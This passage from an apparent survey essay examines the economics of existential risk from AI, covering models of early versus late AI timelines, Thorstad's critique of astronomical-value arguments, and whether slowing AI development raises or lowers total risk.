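where p is the probability of the scenario and n measures how relevant today's work would be to it. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates. The median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on early AI was about three times as valuable, even though early AI was much less likely.

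This calculation ignores growth, which was central to Ord's argument. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the other extreme and assumes that today's work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in all past work on a problem leads to 1% more at every later date. Future resources then drop out of the formula, and what matters is h, the amount of work done so far:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

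The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work. The result is 0.66, which makes work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and concluded only weakly that early scenarios deserved more attention. This caution was justified, because multiplying the lowest individual estimates in the first model gives about 0.1, while multiplying the highest gives about 150. The firmer conclusion is that an unlikely scenario can still deserve a lot of work.

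The probabilities have also changed since 2015. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives 2038 as the median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord therefore puts more than half the probability within the next 20 years. If early and later AI were equally likely and the other 2015 medians still held, Cotton-Barratt's models would favour work on early AI by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. The other medians are surely out of date too, because the field has grown a great deal.

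Ord nevertheless warns against planning only for an early date. His 80% range for when AI will transform the world runs from 3 to 100 years, and he puts the chance of it happening within five years at about 1 in 5. A book that takes five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI could not arrive first. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for early AI. The 20% reduction covers only the chance of being too late. Ord adds that direct work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which can be a larger reason to do it soon.

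A late arrival would also change which projects are useful. By 2035, different companies could be leading, the balance of power between the United States and China could have shifted, and AI could have caused high unemployment. Ord therefore favours doing less work that depends on the details of today's world and being more open to policies that seem politically impossible now. In this case, nearsightedness is a reason to prepare flexibly rather than to wait.

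Money is useful only if there is time to spend it, so the best rate of spending on safety depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) is expected. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a fund that tries to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well. If the safety problem was hard, the best plan was to spend about 35% of the fund a year during the 2020s when the median arrival date was 2030, but only roughly 5 or 6% when it was 2050. In the model, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A fund that can't yet afford to reach the steep part does better to save if it expects to have time.

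The modellers also tested a "fire alarm", a clear sign shortly before AGI arrives that lets the fund spend its remaining money in time. In one version, the fund spent 10% of its money over the last six months, which raised the chance of success by 36% relative to having no alarm. With a full year of warning and 20% of the money spent in that year, the increase was 56%. The best plan with an alarm also involved spending more in the earlier years, even though an alarm might seem to favour saving. The inputs are the modellers' guesses, and the results depend on people recognising the alarm and on there still being enough useful work to fund.

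Fear of looking foolish can distort these choices in either direction. Cotton-Barratt thought it kept people away from early scenarios, because twenty years of preparation would look like a waste if AI did not come soon. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that people also avoid long projects because they imagine their regret if AI makes the work obsolete. A five-year project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative would still be the better choice even if the risk of obsolescence halved its expected value.

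Ord proposes dividing the work. Governments and the AI safety community should make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible date, but no individual has to prepare for all of them. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should not give it up just because AI might arrive first.

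## What is it worth to reduce a risk that never goes away?

Surviving this century is worth more if a long future follows, and a high risk in every later century makes a long future unlikely. Many advocates of reducing existential risk believe both that the risk this century is very high, say 20%, and that reducing it has astronomical value because so many people could live in the future. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that the high risk undermines the claim of astronomical value, unless the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

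### The Simple Model

The argument starts from a model by Ord that Thorstad calls the Simple Model. The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r. It also assumes that every catastrophe causes extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards.

This century contributes v if humanity survives it, which has a probability of 1 − r. The next contributes v with a probability of (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is

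V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth 4v, or four centuries of human life, if the risk is 20% a century, and 999v if the risk is 0.1% a century.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and that later risks stay the same. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

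fr × v/r = fv

The gain does not depend on the risk r. Halving this century's risk gains half a century's worth of value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing it altogether gains only v, the value of one century. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so Thorstad also compares equal cuts in percentage points. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01v/r, which is 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. On this comparison, the same cut is worth less when the risk is higher.

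A small fraction of v can still be large. If a century holds 10 billion lives, taking one percentage point off a 20% risk is worth the equivalent of 500 million lives. But the model casts doubt on the claim that even minuscule reductions in risk outweigh nearly everything else people could do. Cutting this century's risk by a trillionth gains a trillionth of v, or about a hundredth of one life. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

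### Lasting reductions and growing value

A reduction that lasts for several centuries is worth more, but perhaps not enough to change the conclusion. Eliminating all risk for N centuries gains Nv. If people could instead cut the risk by a fraction f in every century for ever, the gain would be

f/(1 − f) × v/r

Permanently halving r therefore gains v/r, which is 5v at a starting risk of 20% a century. Even a permanent 90% cut gains only 45v, because at the remaining risk of 2% a century, most futures still end within a hundred centuries. Thorstad doubts that anyone could achieve such a cut today, since it would require institutions, or their successors, to keep working for as long as humanity lasts.

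Later centuries might also be worth more than this one, if populations grow or lives improve. If the Nth century is worth N times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains fv/r. If it is worth N² times as much, the gain is fv(2 − r)/r². Under the N² assumption, a 10% cut gains 4.5v if the risk is 20% a century, and 49,950v if it is 0.2%. Growth matters far more to someone who thinks the risk is low than to a pessimist, who doesn't expect humanity to reach the most valuable centuries.

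### A risk that falls

The calculation changes if humanity is living through a time of perils, a phrase that Thorstad takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In the simplest case, all the unusual danger falls in this century, and the risk then drops permanently to a lower level, s. Surviving this century is now worth v/s instead of v/r, so cutting its risk by a fraction f gains

fr × v/s

If a 20% transition risk is followed by a risk of 0.01% a century, surviving the transition is worth 10,000v. Cutting the transition risk from 20% to 10% is then worth a tenth of that, or 1,000v. The table shows what the same cut is worth under other assumptions.

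| Risk in later centuries | Value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% |
|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 0.5v |
| Falls to 10%, because the cut is permanent | 5v |
| Falls to 1% | 10v |
| Falls to 0.1% | 100v |
| Falls to 0.01% | 1,000v |

Making a one-time transition safer is worth less if the risk in the centuries afterwards is high, but not if the transition risk itself is high. With a later risk of 0.01%, each percentage point removed from the transition risk gains 100v, whether that risk starts at 20% or at 2%. "20% this century" describes both the top and bottom rows of the table, although their values differ by a factor of 2,000.

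The dangerous period also has to be short. If it lasts for several centuries at 20% each, people who survive this one may die in the next. For a 10% cut in this century's risk and a later risk of 0.01%, *High risk, low reward* gives a value of 160v if the danger lasts two centuries, 27v if it lasts ten, and 0.1v if it lasts fifty. (One sentence of the paper pairs the 160v with a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16v at that level.)

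Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Either can expect a long and happy life after surviving that period. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and good reason to spend heavily on safety. The second has less than one chance in 10^35 of surviving and would do better to enjoy the time left.

### The billion-year example

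*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* applies this reasoning to published estimates. The first alleged mistake is using cumulative risk where risk per period would be more informative.

The main example comes from Bostrom, who imagined in 2013 that a billion people would live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which makes 10^16 future lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation.

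The multiplication is correct, but Thorstad points out in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* that the 10^−8 must be subtracted from the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. With a constant risk of r per century, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For this chance to reach even 10^−8, r can be no higher than about 1.8 in a million (the paper prints 1.6 in a million, a small slip). Thorstad notes that a change that looks tiny in cumulative risk therefore requires the risk per century to fall by a factor of about 100,000 from the level that many people in the field believe humanity faces now.

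Thorstad also objects that nobody alive today controls most of the cumulative risk. People can reduce the danger in this century and perhaps in the next few, but they have little influence over the millionth. Later generations would have to cooperate, and earlier ones could not make them. If the target is an average risk of one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

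Defenders of Bostrom's estimate reply that the dispute is about empirical modelling assumptions and that neither side has made a mathematical mistake. The estimate requires only some chance that the later risk will fall to one in a million for reasons other than the present generation's efforts. Suppose that this chance is one in a million if humanity survives the century. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% then adds 0.01 × 0.000001, or 10^−8, to the chance of lasting a billion years. Very low extinction rates do occur in nature, since the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, but that record is weak evidence about a species that builds weapons.

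I think the reply shows that "mistake" is the wrong word, because a constant risk is also an assumption, and Bostrom never made it. Thorstad is still right that "a millionth of a percentage point" gives a poor idea of what anyone would have to do. In the Simple Model, a century with a billion people is worth a billion lives, so a gain of 100 million lives requires a 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%. That is two million times the reduction in Bostrom's sentence, but far smaller than a 100,000-fold fall.

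### Other dangers in the background

The second alleged mistake is to ignore background risk, which shortens the future that any one safety measure can protect. Thorstad's example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of preventing biological catastrophes. They imagined a $250 billion programme that reduced the risk of such a catastrophe by 1%, and assumed that without one, 10 billion people would live on Earth for a million years. On their highest estimate of the risk, 2% a century, the programme would cost about 12.5 cents for each year of life saved.

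If the total risk from all causes is 20% a century, humanity can expect to last only four more centuries, not 10,000. The cost then rises to about $50 per year of life. If the programme also works for only one century instead of for ever, the cost is $250. Thorstad uses $100 as a rough benchmark for the best global health charities, so the programme goes from hundreds of times better than the benchmark to worse than it.

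This result again depends on the total risk staying at 20%. Even a small chance of a very long future would restore the original estimate. For example, a 1 in 400 chance that humanity lasts as long as the nautilus family adds 1.25 million years to humanity's expected lifespan, more than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

Background risk came up again in a discussion where Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked whether longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, had answered Thorstad. Trammell said that every important argument in Thorstad's papers had been refuted before Thorstad wrote it. His example concerned a different paper, *The Scope of Longtermism*. He argued that donating to organisations that watch for asteroids does more good in the long term than the best global health charity does in the short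 term. A commenter objected that, if AI is very dangerous in the near term, an asteroid survey might run for only three decades before AI made it irrelevant. Trammell accepted this as a reasonable way to challenge the asteroid argument, but couldn't find it in Thorstad's paper.

The third alleged mistake is to assume that the population will grow as large as resources allow, when falling birth rates may mean that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

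### What a constant yearly rate implies

Economists also have to decide how much the possibility of extinction should reduce the weight of future benefits. The *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, works out what follows if that rate never changes:

| Period | Chance that humanity survives |
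|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% |
| 5,000 years | 0.7% |
| 10,000 years | Less than 1 in 22,000 |

Rendall finds the first figure plausible, if depressing, and the other two far too low. A rate that seems reasonable for the next few decades becomes a strong prediction when someone extends it over thousands of years. In the Simple Model, the Stern rate makes the whole future worth only about 9.5v.

One of Rendall's objections is that Stern's rate may be wrong. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought it was at least ten times too high. If Stern's rate and a rate of 0.01% a year are equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, and the expected value of the future rises to about 54v. Nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

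But this uncertainty doesn't make halving this century's risk any more valuable. The gain is 0.5v whether Stern or Ng is right, so it is also 0.5v for someone unsure which of them is. If the future is likely to be long because the risk is low in every century, then halving this century's risk removes little. A lower rate does make it more valuable to prevent a danger of known size, such as a particular asteroid, because the people saved face less risk from other dangers.

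The Simple Model's conclusion about proportional cuts therefore holds for any constant risk, known or unknown. To escape it, the risk has to fall.

### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Pessimists usually blame today's high risk on new technology. Thorstad argues that since future technology will be more powerful, they need a reason to expect it to be less dangerous. *High risk, low reward* examines three such reasons, including the economic argument that growth brings safety.

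Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad objects that neither explains why wisdom should grow quickly or how much risk it would remove. One of the virtues Ord lists is unity. A country with 5% of the world's people already has reason to care about a twentieth of the harm from extinction, so a single country containing everyone would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent it. Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall by a much larger factor.

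Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these account for very little of the one-in-six risk that Ord estimated for this century. A few colonists on Mars probably could not stop a hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth. Colonies light years away might have time to prepare for a threat, but humanity won't have them for many thousands of years, which is too late because the time of perils has to be short.

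The paper does not assess the argument that matters most for AI. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every existential risk, but says the questions involved are too difficult to address in one paper. That is a fair limit for a paper on existential risk in general, but the paper therefore does not refute the strongest case for treating AI as a one-time transition.

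Rendall makes part of that case, and gives a 5 or 10% chance that a benign superintelligence, space settlement or some other development will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure wasn't 0.5% or 50%, Rendall called it a subjective judgement but felt fairly confident that 0.5% was too low.

In a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, Carl Shulman says existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He expects cheap detection and sterilisation to defeat biological threats, local production to help economies recover from disruption, and AI systems with the right goals to block those with the wrong ones. AI police might also enforce a ban, for billions of years, on wars with weapons of mass destruction.

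Unlike the appeal to wisdom, Shulman's list includes a defence for each major danger, but it doesn't establish how low the risk would go. The defences would have to work against weapons that nobody has invented yet. Several of the defences also depend on the same AI systems, so a fault in those systems could disable many defences at once.

A commenter in the discussion that Mathers started asked why longtermists who are very pessimistic about controlling AI don't give their money to malaria charities instead. Under the formula for a falling risk, reducing the transition risk by one percentage point is worth the same however high that risk is, so expecting AI to go badly is no reason to give up on reducing the risk. A better reason to give up would be that their work makes no difference to the risk, or that the danger would continue after a success.

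### How likely does lasting safety have to be?

Thorstad concluded that the arguments for a time of perils were inconclusive. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replies that this isn't enough to defeat the case for reducing existential risk. Even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, unless some equally large possible harm cancels them out. Someone who calculates with only the most likely model will leave out that chance.

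Using the numbers above, suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century for ever, and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this century. Halving this century's risk gains 0.5v in the first case and 1,000v in the second, so the expected gain is about 10.5v, compared with 0.5v under the more likely model alone. The unlikely case contributes more than half of the expected gain as long as its probability is above about 1 in 2,000.

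In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) takes the same approach with much larger numbers. By one estimate, the future could contain 10^52 happy people. Even if that estimate has only a 0.01% chance of being right, and Thorstad's objections make reducing the risk a hundred times less valuable, the expected number of future lives is still far greater than any short-term programme could save.

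Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that people who use it assign a probability without arguing for it. Anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes, such as Thorstad's "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. That scenario deserves a probability below 10^−100, not 1%. Most detailed stories about the far future must have very low probabilities because they contradict one another.

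In Thorstad's account, the time-of-perils hypothesis that supports very high estimates combines four claims:

- Existential risk this century is very high, perhaps 10 to 20%.
- It will fall quickly and dramatically within a few centuries.
- It will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000.
- It will then stay low, without exception, for a million or a billion years.

Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that the combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even of 10^−15.

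Chappell answered that the essay was about how expected value works and did not argue for any particular probability. Calling a hypothesis inconclusive or probably false doesn't settle the matter when a probability of 1% would be enough. Chappell also found the carols far less credible than the time of perils. I agree, because nobody is trying to bring the carols about, whereas most people want humanity to survive and some of them work on it. Pessimists already believe the first claim on the list. The fourth is much harder to support, since a single bad century in a million years could undo all the others.

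Thorstad's second answer is that longtermists can't keep relying on small probabilities. An interview quoted in the discussion that Mathers started calls this line of argument "shedding zeros". Longtermists claim that their projects are many orders of magnitude better than the alternatives, and each objection removes some of those orders. Their projects may still be better if the danger has only a small probability of ending, but the case for them may also depend on small probabilities that the population will be enormous and that a moral theory accepting long-shot bets is correct.

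For example, suppose that halving this century's risk gains 1,000v only if three independent claims are all true, and that each has a 1% chance. The expected gain from that case is 0.001v, much less than the 0.5v that the Simple Model gives without any of those claims. An estimate that starts from 10^52 people can be multiplied by many more small probabilities and still be large, but the argument then depends entirely on that number. If the claims are not independent, because one development, such as a well-behaved superintelligence, would make several of them true, their joint probability could be much higher.

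The list of four claims also requires risk to fall faster than the argument needs. A commenter on Chappell's essay first objected that a very long future requires absurd confidence. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 in the 50th century and halved every century after that, it would be about 10^−18 by the 100th. The commenter withdrew the objection after realising that the risk could fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/N in century N.

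Suppose the risk is 20% this century, 10% in the next, 2% in the tenth and 0.2% in the hundredth. The risk takes 10,000 centuries to fall by a factor of 10,000 and never reaches zero. Yet humanity would have about a 3% chance of lasting a billion years, and its expected survival within that time would be about 430,000 centuries. Halving this century's risk would be worth more than 50,000v.

That gain depends on the world actually becoming safer. If the estimates fell only because humanity's survival was evidence that the risk had been low and constant all along, halving this century's risk would still gain only 0.5v.

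## Does slowing AI development raise or lower the total risk?

Slowing AI development would give people more time to make AI safe, but it would also prolong the dangers the world already faces. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, study this trade-off for technology as a whole in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In the 2024 version, they conclude that faster progress typically lowers the total risk of an existential catastrophe or leaves it unchanged. It is harder to say whether this holds for AI alone.

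### Less time at each dangerous level

In their first model, the world moves through a series of technology levels, A, each with its own hazard rate, λ(A). A level covers everything people know how to do, so it might include both easy ways to engineer viruses and quick ways to make vaccines. Society passes through every level in the same order, and only the speed can change.

To find the cumulative hazard H, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the hazard rate over technology levels instead of over time:

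H = ∫ λ(A) dt = ∫ λ(A) × (dt/dA) dA

Here dt/dA is the time society takes to gain one more unit of technology. Faster progress shortens that time without changing the hazard rate at each technology level, so H falls.

Suppose the world has to pass through three levels, with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.2% a year, before it reaches lasting safety.

| | 20 years at each level | 10 years at each level |
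|---|---|---|
| Risk within the first 20 years | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Total risk | 14.8% | 7.7% |

Doubling the speed almost triples the risk over 20 years, because the most dangerous level arrives sooner, but it roughly halves the total. Someone who looked only at the 20-year figure would think speeding up was a mistake. In slides for a 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that caring about the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. That reverses the usual expectation that people who care most about the distant future should want to go slowly.

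If the hazard rate never drops far enough for long-run survival, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, but a permanent one might make long-run survival possible. For example, suppose the hazard rate is 1% a year divided by A. If A equals 1 + t after t years, the cumulative hazard H grows without limit, but if A equals (1 + t)², H never exceeds 0.01 and the chance of surviving forever is about 99%.

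At the opposite extreme, permanent stagnation would keep the hazard rate at its present level forever, so catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again, and if this happened enough times, a standoff would presumably end in disaster.

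A temporary halt is far less serious. If the hazard is 0.1% a year, stopping all technology for ten years adds about 0.01 to the cumulative hazard. Even if technology stagnated permanently at that hazard, humanity would survive another 1,000 years on average, which could be longer than it would last if it kept growing and never became safe.

### When progress itself is dangerous

The result changes if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. In *Life and Growth* (2016), the economist Charles Jones compares this to Russian roulette. If there are ten experiments to come, each with a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6% whether they take ten years or a hundred, so slowing down only delays the danger. Stopping after the fifth experiment would cut the total to 4.9%.

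Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by letting the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress, dA/dt, raised to a power ζ (zeta):

λ = c × A^α × (dA/dt)^ζ

The constants c and α set how dangerous each level is to reach. Adding up over technology levels again gives

H = ∫ c × A^α × (dA/dt)^(ζ − 1) dA

When ζ is 1, speed drops out of the formula. The table uses other values of ζ for a stretch of development that carries a 10% risk at normal speed.

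| ζ | How the danger arises | Half speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | From time spent at each level | 19% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | From new steps, which are safer when taken together | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| 1 | From new steps, each with a fixed risk | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | From new steps, which are riskier when hurried | 5.1% | 19% |

A value above 1 might be right if engineers who hurry have less time to learn from one experiment before they start the next.

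Slowing AI development and stopping it can have opposite effects. When ζ is 0.5, developing at half speed raises the total risk, but a complete halt removes the transition risk because nobody runs the later experiments. A slowdown has none of that benefit if every experiment is still run eventually.

The world probably faces both state risk and transition risk. In the December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". The reasoning appears in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers. If the hazard rises more than in proportion to the speed of experimentation, faster growth raises transition risk while it lowers state risk. The safest speed may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

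Suppose that, at today's speed, a stretch of development carries a cumulative hazard of 0.02 from the time it takes and 0.08 from hurried steps, with ζ equal to 2. The total risk is then 9.5%. At half speed, each hazard is 0.04 and the risk falls to 7.7%. At a quarter of today's speed, the risk returns to 9.5%, and at a tenth it reaches 18.8%. If the two starting hazards were swapped, the safest speed would be double today's.

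2PM concludes that slowing technological progress usually raises the chance of civilisational failure. The quoted passage doesn't support that, because even if the safest speed of progress is above zero, it may be well below the present speed.

### Will richer societies buy more safety?

None of this explains why advanced technology would ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic explanation with their "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which the hazard rate rises and then falls as societies get richer. Environmental economists describe pollution with a similar curve.

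In this model, a planner decides what share x of society's potential consumption people actually enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, either by banning risky technologies or by paying for things like pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

λ = c × A^α × x^β

so technology raises it and sacrifices lower it. Early on, people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal to them, and the planner sacrifices nothing. The hazard rate rises with technology. Later, giving up some consumption hurts less and people have a better future to lose. The planner then cuts x fast enough to bring the hazard rate down.

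One of several conditions for long-run survival is that β is greater than α, meaning that society can reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. If it can't, only an endless fall in consumption would make people safe.

Another condition is that extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer. The parameter γ (gamma) represents this rate. At γ = 1.5, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar by about 65%. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially and humanity has some chance of lasting. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate keeps falling, but too slowly to keep catastrophe from being certain. Catastrophe is also certain if γ is below 1, because the hazard rate settles above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence for values above 1.

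Survival also requires growth to stay fast. Under the simulation's parameters, survival would be impossible if technology grew only as the fourth power of time, which is slower than any constant percentage rate in the long run.

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and sets today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year. The rate peaks below 0.2% around the middle of this century and in the long run falls by 0.4% a year, which halves it about every 170 years. In the simulation, humanity today has about a 65% chance of surviving for ever. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year halt would lower it by about 0.6. These effects are small because the leap removes only ten years at roughly today's hazard rate and the halt adds only ten, while most of the danger comes later.

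Thorstad thought the Kuznets curve was the best argument for a time of perils. But according to a forum summary of *High risk, low reward*, he objected that in an earlier draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper the danger came from consumption, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers him. The model still assumes that a large enough sacrifice can push the hazard as low as anyone likes, which may be false of a technology that people don't know how to control.

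Wealth may not make people more cautious either. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Trammell said that new goods can reverse the link between wealth and the willingness to give up consumption for safety. If inventors keep producing things that rich people want, an extra dollar stays valuable to them, and they are less willing to give it up for safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that a lack of coordination could prevent the curve from appearing. Even if everyone is willing to pay for safety, each country or company may prefer that another slow down first.

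### When safety has its own timetable

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result. In it, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k − 2), where k measures how fast technology advances. Raising k from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers humanity's chance of surviving forever from 13.5% to zero.

The acceleration is fatal because safety doesn't speed up with it. Society reaches each level of technology sooner and with weaker protection, so the hazard at that level rises instead of staying fixed. Something similar could happen with AI if legislation, treaties or safety research took a set number of years however fast companies improved their models.

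In their Kuznets model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the planner weighs consumption against safety correctly. They say that a worse policy could weaken or overturn their result, but they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting for a slowdown to reduce the total risk. They also acknowledge Shulman and Thornley's argument that current policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

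In the paper's Kuznets model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads them to accept strict regulation sooner, so the paper is not an argument against regulating AI. It is more tentative about transition risk, which acceleration can raise or lower even with the best policy.

### From all technology to AI alone

The argument for acceleration requires everything that affects the hazard rate to move forward together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that it does not cover bringing some technologies forward without the others. For example, speeding up vaccine development while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may well reduce the danger from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

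Some commentators apply the result to AI anyway. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, ends by warning that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years means less exposure than taking them in twenty. That is correct if the danger comes from the time between steps. If each step has a fixed risk, the total is the same in both cases, and if hurrying makes the steps more dangerous, taking them in five years is riskier.

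In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early version of the Kuznets model asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk usually cover 20 to 100. If superintelligence arrives within a decade or two, humanity will face most of the danger before growth has made people much richer, unless AI speeds up growth enormously.

Slowing only AI gives other protections time to catch up, but it also delays any help AI would give against other dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests redirecting effort instead of slowing science as a whole. If transformative AI could come soon, favouring protective technologies for several years might be quite valuable.

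Gan applies the same accounting to AI, using the 18-month scenario with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Half of the hazard at full speed comes from operating AI systems and half from advancing to stronger ones. One rule in the model reserves computing power for customers and safety research, which lengthens the scenario from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this slowdown raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to each dangerous system for longer. But in ten versions of the model in which research provides protection, the rule lowers the probability by 15 to 71 points.

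A pause can help in this model even if nobody learns anything from it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later moves through the most dangerous levels faster. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points for this reason alone. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the existing system is by then too dangerous to keep running for another year.

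The benefit of catching up disappears if a sudden burst of progress is more dangerous than steady progress (ζ above 1). This is the worry about a "compute overhang", in which unused chips pile up during a pause and allow very fast progress once it ends.

The effect on risk also depends on who slows down. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if they race. A 24-month pause by both lowers it to 6.7%. If only the leader pauses, it has about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, and the risk is 29% at best. If the full-speed period of development lasts 36 months instead of 18, the risk after the joint pause is 26.1%. These figures follow from assumed hazards and do not estimate the effect of a real agreement.

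### Adding up the risks of waiting

The 2022 forum analysis *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* makes a simpler comparison by treating superintelligence as a single transition. It compares how much one more year of preparation would reduce the danger of that transition with how much the year would add in other risks.

The starting guess is that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Each year of safety research is assumed to remove one percentage point, so the danger would be gone after 50 years. On the other side are the state risks of waiting, taken mostly from Ord:

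| Source of danger | Chance of existential catastrophe per century |
|---|---|
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

Together these come to about 0.003% a year, about 1/300 of the assumed benefit of a year's research. At that rate, a 1,000-year delay would add only about 3%.

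Other new technologies are a much bigger reason to hurry. Ord estimates the risk this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made dangers. Their combined risk is about 8%, close to the 10% he gives for AI. A superintelligence with the right goals might get humanity through these dangers safely if it came first, but rushing to build it would leave less time to give it the right goals. The analysis therefore supports slowing the other dangerous technologies as well, although this would take a great deal of international cooperation.

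An 8% risk spread evenly over the century is about 0.09% a year. At that rate, a year of delay still looks worthwhile, but the margin shrinks from a factor of 300 to about 11. The author argues that the guesses need to be right only to within a factor of ten. An error that large fits easily within a margin of 300 but only barely within a margin of 11.

The sharpest objection was to the assumed rate of safety progress. A reviewer would have been very surprised if cutting the risk from 50% to 49% took about as long as cutting it from 2% to 1%, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. The author replied that more researchers and more relevant work might cancel out the diminishing returns, but conceded perhaps underestimating this effect. If each year instead removed 2% of the remaining risk, the first year would still remove one percentage point. After 50 years, the risk would be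 18% instead of zero, and another year would remove less than 0.4 points. How long to wait then depends on when the yearly gain falls below the yearly risk from everything else.

Delay could also make the transition itself more dangerous. Cheaper chips would let more groups build superintelligence, including some that could not afford a safety team, and a war between great powers could end cooperation on safety.

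The reviewer also doubted that a superintelligence with the right goals would remove all other existential risks, a claim the author took to be true by definition. Another commenter thought that governments might go to war against such a superintelligence, especially if it were only moderately more capable than people. If it removed only half of the other risks, each year of waiting would add half as much to the total risk, because humanity would face the other half of those risks anyway.

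## How long is it worth waiting before taking a one-time risk?

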